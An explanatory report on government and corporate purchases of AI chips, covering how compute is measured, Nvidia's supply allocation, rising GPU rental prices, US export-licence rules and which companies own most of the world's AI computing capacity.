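# Government and corporate purchases of AI chips and their effect on access to computing power

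## What is a data-centre GPU, and how is computing capacity counted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Each GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. Technology companies have bought them in fast-growing numbers since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, to build AI models and run them for customers. Governments also buy them for university researchers, public services and intelligence agencies, mostly on a smaller scale. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a tally of publicly known installations, lists 200,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, a private data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and 23,536 at JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany.

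The supply of AI chips has not kept up with demand. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates make up much of the public record on the subject. Large purchases therefore affect who can build the most capable AI systems and how much computing power remains for everyone else. These purchases are hard to compare because announcements may give a number of chips, a sum of money or an amount of electricity, and an order may take years to become a working machine.

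### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Building or using one means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. Many of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. GPUs were already good at this because drawing the images in a video game takes similar arithmetic. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job but aren't GPUs, and the term "AI chip" covers them all. The industry calls the capacity they provide "compute".

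Engineers measure computing work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model that the company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, a low precision that AI developers now commonly use. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run.

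Developers therefore join thousands of chips into a cluster, in which each chip handles part of the job and constantly exchanges results with the others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems of more than 100,000 chips, whose hardware costs billions of dollars and which use as much power as a medium-sized city. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that using more chips accounts for 40% of the growth in training compute, more than longer training runs (about 33%) or better chips (about 27%).

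### From a design to a working system

Nvidia and its rival AMD design GPUs but rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data and is the chip's most expensive component. They ship it to TSMC, which combines memory and processor in one package. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the slowest in late 2025.

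The finished package cannot work by itself, so server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount it alongside ordinary processors, network connections and power supplies. In the H100's generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper, a typical server held eight GPUs. In the next generation, Blackwell, the most common unit is the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one such rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, according to price data collected by Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the price of the GPU alone at $30,000 to $40,000.

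The racks also need network switches, storage, cooling, a power supply, a building and land. The data centre that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had capital costs of about $35 billion when Epoch AI ranked it the largest in the world. A "chip purchase" is therefore usually the purchase of a whole system, and a buyer who has no electricity for the chips cannot use them. Many organisations avoid this problem by renting time on a system that a cloud company buys and houses.

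### One unit for different chips

A count of chips is a poor measure of capacity because one chip can do many times as much work as another. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratios below are calculated from Epoch AI's data.

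| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (a weakened version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 (2020) | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| H100 (2022) | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 2.5 |

An order for 100,000 GB200s would provide about 17 times the computing capacity of an order for 100,000 H20s, but a headline could describe both in the same words.

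The unit is based on specifications, but real performance also depends on memory, software and the speed at which chips exchange data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It can be quite inaccurate for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A Russian-language account of the same work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has eight times the modelled inference capacity of an H200, a far wider gap than the one between their peak speeds. When Epoch AI tested this measure of inference capacity with a real model, though, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput.

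### Why companies talk in gigawatts

Companies often give their computing capacity as electrical power, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Power is now one of the limits on how fast they can expand, and they can state a building's capacity in gigawatts before choosing its chips.

Power figures can be hard to interpret because they may cover only the chips or also the equipment around them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the server brings the figure to 1,275 watts, and adding its share of the other computing equipment brings it to about 1,450. Cooling and electrical losses add more. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports an estimate in Stanford University's AI Index 2026 that AI data centres worldwide had a total power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips accounted for 11.8 gigawatts.

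OpenAI provides the best example of a conversion because it has disclosed its capacity for three years running: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gave a 90% probability that the figure covers only the power used by computing equipment, not cooling. It then had to guess which chips were using that power. Because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions resembled what Nvidia had been selling about three months earlier. By the end of 2025, that meant roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells.

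A Hopper chip with its surrounding equipment uses about 1,450 watts and counts as one H100-equivalent, while a GB200 uses about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. In that three-to-two mix, 1.9 gigawatts can power about 660,000 Hoppers and 450,000 Blackwells, or 1.1 million physical chips. Together they equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips and allows for rounding in OpenAI's figure, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

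The estimate depends a good deal on the assumed mix of chips. The same power would have supplied 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were a Hopper and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. A second method gives some support to the estimate. It divides OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by the going hourly price of a GPU and gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

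### Ordered, deployed, owned and used

Reports of chip deals often don't distinguish between the chips a company has ordered, the chips that are working, the chips it owns and the chips it uses, even though these numbers can differ enormously.

Counting orders gives the largest and least certain total. By July 2026 Air Street Press had found announcements of 1.66 million GPUs in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, the family that includes the NVL72. Another 308,640 were being installed, and 100,128 were working. The index covers only identifiable projects and misses most of the chips Nvidia had delivered, since Huang had reported shipments of three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. The 5% of tracked chips that were working therefore cannot be taken as the share for the whole industry, but it does show that announcements can far exceed working capacity. OpenAI's contracts show a similar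 gap. They totalled 26 gigawatts by mid-2026, while the company was using 1.9 gigawatts six months earlier.

Delivered chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The evidence on the delay is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put it at about three months in May 2025 and at "weeks" later that year, but the delay between sale and use could be longer because Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before the cloud company receives the machine.

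The company that owns AI chips may not be the one that uses them. Five large cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it became part of SpaceX) owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. A company's AI laboratory may also use only some of the company's chips. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about 1.6 million of them to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Much of the remainder went to Google's cloud business and to products such as recommendation systems.

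Even a chip in use is not always busy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate China's capacity from the work its chips must be doing. It assumes that chips serving requests are active 40% to 70% of the time, and that only 10% to 30% of all installed chips are running at a given moment. Those ranges come largely from conversations with people in the field, and the article calls the choice of rate the most important factor in the calculation.

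### The world total

No official body counts AI chips, and most designers do not publish their sales. To estimate Nvidia's, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue among chip models, using executives' statements to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China and three million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% above his figure, and 2.5 million Blackwells, about 15% below it.

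Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. The Amazon figures are the weakest because they rest on few disclosures. Epoch AI divides the total among owners using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, financial analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For most of the sales estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

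Published totals differ mainly because they refer to different dates. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's first count exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, but that count used Nvidia revenue data only up to October 2025. The later figure for the end of 2025 is 20 million. Designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by then, but the match is a coincidence, since older chips count for less than one H100 and newer ones for more. Business Today gives Stanford's figure for early 2026 as 17.1 million, calling the units "GPUs" in one place and H100-equivalents in another. Stanford's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year matches the rate in Epoch AI's January data, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

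If the world had about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, as the estimates above imply, 2.6-fold growth over the following year would bring cumulative sales to about 31 million by mid-2026. This total is the product of two rounded estimates, and it includes chips not yet installed and any since retired. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

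## Who decides which orders for AI chips are filled?

Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Component makers limit how many chips Nvidia can deliver, and Nvidia chooses which customers receive them first. Many foreign buyers also need the US government's approval to receive the chips.

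### Capacity booked years ahead

Nvidia has to book capacity with TSMC, the memory makers and the companies that package and test chips long before delivery. It reports these bookings as supply commitments, meaning money promised for future components and factory capacity. They came to $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing, quoted in *Primary documents*, an online collection of extracts from company filings. They rose to $119 billion by April 2026, $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October.

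Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion of that latest total by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following twelve months. It attributes most of the increase since July to multi-year agreements to buy memory. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, even though manufacturers are already moving production towards AI systems and away from other customers.

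Packaging needs its own factories and materials. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), a German report on the same results, describes agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further investments in the billions at SPIL, another packaging firm. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that connect a package to its circuit board, will raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the earlier level. Kress said Nvidia might also prepay suppliers to speed up their expansion. But new production lines take time to build, and rival chip designers cannot supply their own customers from capacity that Nvidia has reserved.

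Booking this far ahead is risky because Nvidia may lose the customers it expected. In 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in a single quarter for excess stock and purchase obligations. Few companies could absorb such a loss. The risk also gives Nvidia a reason to favour customers who commit early, because it can use their orders to judge how much capacity it can safely reserve.

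### Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. "Hyperscale" customers, which Nvidia (2026) defines as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of this, or 56%. The other 44% came from newer cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises. Nvidia does not break down the hyperscale figure by company, so the exact share of the four or five biggest buyers is unclear.

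Nvidia's reported growth rates imply that the hyperscale share was about 69% a year earlier. By this measure, Nvidia has become less dependent on its largest customers. But the change may overstate how far chips have spread, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from the newer cloud companies.

Two unnamed direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2025, up from 14% and 11% for the top two a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows*. Nvidia's direct customers are often manufacturers such as Foxconn or Quanta, which build the chips into servers and sell them on, though many readers assumed that these two were technology giants. Cloud companies usually buy through such manufacturers and count as indirect customers. Two of those indirect customers each contributed more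 than 10% of revenue, mostly through the same two direct customers.

Newer figures of this kind are late because Nvidia has delayed its full filing for the quarter ending in October 2026 while its independent directors complete an investigation that covers possible breaches of export controls, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verschiebt SEC-Bericht* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that November and that the board later reinstated him.

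### How Nvidia divides its chips

Nvidia does not publish a formula for dividing scarce chips among customers, so outsiders know only what they can learn from executives' remarks and from the results. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that wasn't ready. Requiring data centres to be ready favours experienced buyers. When Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in 2026, its hyperscale customers had the systems in production within about a month, half the time the previous generation had taken.

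Buyers who commit early get a lower price as well as a place in the queue. Nvidia absorbed rising component costs during 2026 to honour the prices on orders it had already accepted. It plans new prices for the financial year that begins in early 2027. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, told The New Indian Express that it had bought much of its stock before prices rose and could partly protect its customers from the increase. It still expected GPU cloud prices in India to rise by 15% to 20% over the next 12 to 18 months.

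Large buyers can secure supply through long-term agreements, while smaller cloud companies and startups have less bargaining power. But Nvidia has reasons not to always serve its largest customers first. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so Nvidia would be in a weak position if it depended entirely on such customers. It also has a financial interest in some smaller buyers, including agreements that give it part of their rental income. Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscale group grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, compared with 71% within it. This does not prove that Nvidia favours smaller buyers, because their demand may have grown faster.

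Nvidia's accounts record advances from customers. A buyer who pays early reduces the risk of Nvidia's supply commitments, but the accounts do not show whether that buyer also gets its chips sooner.

Nvidia told investors in early 2024 that regulators in the European Union, China and elsewhere had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. A dominant seller could use a shortage to reward loyalty, for example by delivering first to customers who also buy its networking equipment or avoid rival chips. Press reports that year described a US Justice Department inquiry into similar concerns. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

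China's market regulator went further in September 2025, announcing a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. China had approved the purchase on the condition, among others, that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which US export controls later made difficult. Nvidia said it complied with the law. Favouritism in allocation would be hard to prove in any of these cases, because deliveries can be late during a shortage for many innocent reasons.

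### The shortages of 2023 and 2026

TSMC's packaging lines were the main bottleneck in the 2023 shortage. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that September that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. TSMC expanded, more H100s reached the market, and the cost of renting one fell.

In 2026 rents rose again, for old chips as well as new ones. By the autumn the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, cost 160% more to rent than in January. The Blackwell B200 cost 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more. Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, so these increases suggest a general shortage of computing power rather than a rush for the latest model.

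The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the demand for H100s to companies that could not obtain enough Blackwell or Rubin chips. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from Taiwan, adds a compatible explanation: more efficient chips and models make more uses of AI worth paying for, so total demand can rise as each calculation becomes cheaper.

The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The table compares published hourly rental prices for one H100. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

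| Measure of H100 rent | Date in 2026 | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | January | just under 2.00 |
| Silicon Data index | early August | nearly 3.00 |
| Ornn, a trading platform | early August | 2.69 |
| Ornn | 7 September | 3.28 |
| Index of neocloud transactions | mid-October | 2.74 |
| Median of 36 advertised rates | 12–18 October | 3.53 |

A customer renting 1,000 H100s all year would pay about $6.9 million more at the higher of the two October figures than at the lower. The measures disagree even more about the B200. If its rent rose by 120% to near Ornn's September price of $6.75, it was close to $3 in January, but Silicon Data's January figure was just under $5. Ornn's H100 price also ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 within 30 days, so the measured change depends heavily on which two dates are compared.

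Customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the market rate in 2026 and will pay the higher rate when those contracts end, while customers who rent by the hour pay any increase immediately. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*). A university or startup without a long contract is therefore more exposed to the shortage than a large company with one, even when they use the same chips.

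### When a foreign order needs a US licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on advanced chips. These controls cover Nvidia GPUs made in Taiwan as well as goods shipped from the United States. The Bureau reviews license applications for some buyers under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally rejects them, and decides the others case by case.

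Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. A rule in force since 19 November extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

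Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Under the November rule, a seller now also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

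This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as one pool, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

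Sellers must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator will not provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator must seek permission if it later starts using them to provide restricted access. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which many online retailers and social media companies use.

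In the Gulf, the United States has used its licensing power as part of wider political agreements. Since 10 July 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates and a list of approved companies have been able to receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) connects the change to military cooperation and to the UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centres. The list includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and several other American companies, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026). Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, will stay on it for only 270 days unless they become US companies. Counted from 10 July, that period ends in early April 2027.

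Saudi Arabia has relied on US approval of individual purchases. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain, a state-backed AI company, received permission in November 2025 to buy 35,000 Blackwell chips but expected to need 400,000 over four years. The chief executive of Luma AI, an American startup about to move some of its work to Saudi Arabia, said the approval had removed the biggest uncertainty. In October 2026, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* still described both Gulf states as dependent on US approvals.

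For China, the answer depends on the chip. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau has considered exports to China case by case since January if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. A GB200 scores about 40,000 and does not. The seller must also certify several facts about supply:

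- The exports will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States.
- They will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

If a company had shipped 200,000 units of an eligible chip to US customers, for example, it could send no more than 100,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample before export. On 20 November, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported that Washington had approved some sales. Three days earlier, Nvidia had issued a revenue forecast that assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

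The table sets out how the rules applied in December 2026 to an order for Blackwell GPUs.

| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Buyer in a country with no destination requirement | No, unless the data-centre test or the buyer's ownership triggers one |
| UAE government and approved companies | No, subject to the same test |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Yes |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
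| Local company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes |
| US-headquartered company in one of those five countries | No, but it must report monthly |
| Company headquartered in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

### The attempt to give American buyers first call

The supply conditions in the China rule resemble a more ambitious proposal from 2025, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reports that the requirement applied to exports to China and other "countries of concern", and that American customers would have had a right of first refusal during a public notice period of at least 15 business days. The bill's first version would also have covered sales to allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

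CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes supporters of the act as wanting to ensure that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants". Nvidia answered that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". That is hard to reconcile with Kress's statement the following year that demand exceeded supply. When two chips need the same scarce memory or packaging, a sale to one customer can delay a sale to another. Nvidia's answer would be stronger if American customers no longer wanted its older chips, but the rise in H200 rents suggests that they still did in 2026.

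A better objection concerned the mechanism itself. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that a foreign buyer would negotiate knowing that an American company could take the chips at the last minute. Such a buyer might offer less or go elsewhere. According to Mondaq, opponents also warned that American partners would turn to Chinese suppliers. That risk depends on whether those suppliers have comparable chips to sell.

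The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill on 9 October 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already urged Republican senators to remove it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House version had no equivalent, because a proposal from two House members never reached a floor vote. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported that negotiators were likely to drop the provision, and Congress passed the final bill without it. The January rule applied part of the idea to China alone, but it relies on a certificate from the seller and gives American customers no formal chance to claim the chips.

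### Priority for defence orders

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to change which orders are filled first. The act allows the president to require companies to put contracts for national defence ahead of other work. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the priority system for most industrial goods. An authorised agency, usually the Department of Defense, gives a contract one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX. A supplier must normally accept a rated order and deliver it before unrated ones if necessary to meet the delivery date. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

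A rating on a contract for servers could therefore pass from the server maker to Nvidia, and a commercial customer might wait longer as a result. The law would be less effective at increasing production because it does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a rating would mostly redistribute chips that Nvidia was already due to receive. Allied governments can ask US authorities for a rating on some defence purchases, but an ordinary research computer would be unlikely to get one.

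In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers, not its ratings, to order companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ratings for particular purchases are harder to trace because they belong to individual contracts, many of which are not public. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a rating had moved AI chips ahead of a commercial order, so a lack of public examples would be weak evidence that this had never happened.

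### A hypothetical order for 10,000 GPUs

If the government of a mid-sized country decided in December 2026 to buy 10,000 GB200s for a national computing centre, it would need 139 racks, which would cost about $445 million to $487 million at SemiAnalysis's estimated price. The racks would provide about 25,000 H100-equivalents and draw 21 megawatts before cooling. This could be the most expensive computer the country has ever bought, but it would amount to less than half a day's sales for Nvidia's data-centre business, which took in about $1.2 billion a day in the quarter to October.

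A government's order could take months to reach Nvidia because the government usually has to approve a budget and hold a tender, while a large cloud company can commit to several years of purchases at once. By the time the government signs, Nvidia's prices may have changed, and the chip specified in the tender may no longer be the best available. Humain's experience gives some idea of the wait for a newer model. In October 2026 it announced plans for Vera Rubin systems that would begin to arrive in mid-2027, and those plans still needed final agreements.

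The government would probably buy through a server maker or a cloud company. Its place in the queue would depend partly on how many chips that intermediary could obtain, and it might not deal directly with Nvidia about the delivery date. A shortage of memory could delay the whole order, even if the government had a good relationship with its suppliers. If the building or its electricity supply were late, Nvidia would have a reason to supply another customer first. A finished site with 21 megawatts of power for the computers, and more for cooling, would be one of the few advantages the government could create.

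Whether the order needs a US licence depends on where the machine will be installed. If the country has no destination requirement, the seller can ship without a licence once it has checked who will use the machine. In Brazil or Malaysia, a local buyer would need US approval, with no guarantee of when it would come. An American cloud company could install the same 10,000 GPUs in the same country without a licence if it filed its monthly reports. A government in a hurry might therefore rent from that company, even if it had planned to own the machine.

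The data-centre test would apply in either case. The cluster's total score would be about 400 million, of which customers based in China or another embargoed country could use only 12 million without a licence. That is about 300 of the 10,000 GPUs, or 3%. A centre that served only domestic universities would have little difficulty complying. A national cloud that rented spare capacity to businesses would have to check, for as long as it operated the chips, who ultimately owned each customer and whether any were local subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

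## Which companies have bought the most chips, and how do they pay?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They could pay for much of it with profits from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such businesses, yet they have signed contracts that would cost many times their annual revenue. Lenders increasingly buy the chips for them, and the AI companies pay over many years, with chip suppliers promising to cover part of any loss.

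### From 28,000 chips to two million

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs and cost about $200 million in 2025 prices, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. In 2024 Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and Meta bought 224,000, the research firm Omdia estimated. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that January that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, a higher figure than Omdia's because it included chips Meta already had.

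xAI put 200,000 chips in one place, Colossus 1, while Microsoft and Meta spread theirs over many sites. Colossus 1 probably held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The study estimates that the hardware cost $7 billion, though such estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year in number of chips and 1.9-fold a year in cost.

Amazon's latest agreement with Nvidia is even larger. Its cloud division will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, including 100,000 for US federal agencies, according to ExecutiveBiz, a news site on government contracting. If each provides at least as much computing power as a GB200, they will add at least five million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google owned at the end of 2025. At SemiAnalysis's price for a Blackwell rack, the GPUs would cost $88 billion to $98 billion, but the order includes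 newer chips that will probably cost more.

The numbers that companies and analysts publish do not all count the same thing.

| Period | Buyer | Chips | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | US government (Summit) | 27,648 V100s | One machine |
| 2024 | Meta | 350,000 H100s | Planned total at the end of the year |
| 2024 | Microsoft | 485,000 Hoppers | Estimated purchases in one year |
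| 2025 | xAI (Colossus 1) | 200,000 H100s and H200s | One site |
| 2027–28 | Amazon | 2 million Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs | Planned additions over two years |

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts

OpenAI's contracts total 26 gigawatts, with 10 for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD's MI450 and 10 for a custom Broadcom chip that had not shipped in volume by July 2026, according to Air Street Press. Anthropic's contracts totaled 6 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Anthropic's total is too low because Amazon and Google have disclosed only part of their supply to the company in gigawatts. In October 2025 Anthropic announced it would use up to one million Google TPUs. Amazon said the same month that a cluster it had built for Anthropic contained nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 330,000 H100-equivalents.

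Buying from several designers makes both companies less dependent on Nvidia's decisions about who gets its chips. It also gives the smaller designers a reason to offer generous terms. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a token price. That right takes effect in stages as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels.

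These contracts are looser than an ordinary order. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia began in September 2025 as a letter of intent, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion by July 2026.

OpenAI cannot pay for 26 gigawatts of chips from its revenue, which was running at about $25 billion a year in February 2026. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy slightly more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. At a similar price, 26 gigawatts would cost roughly $900 billion, not including buildings.

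### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' share at 71%, compared with 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly a quarter of the world total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its own TPUs provided nearly four million of its five million H100-equivalents. The other four companies had bought most of their capacity from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners. Everyone else, including xAI, the neoclouds, universities and every government outside China, owned less than a quarter.

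Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the sales estimates described earlier among buyers. Because both the sales and each buyer's share are uncertain, it repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median result. For Google's TPUs, 90% of the results fall between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them, and chips in a joint venture under the technology company, even when outside investors own part of them. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. One estimate is that somewhat more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, they would make up only about 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

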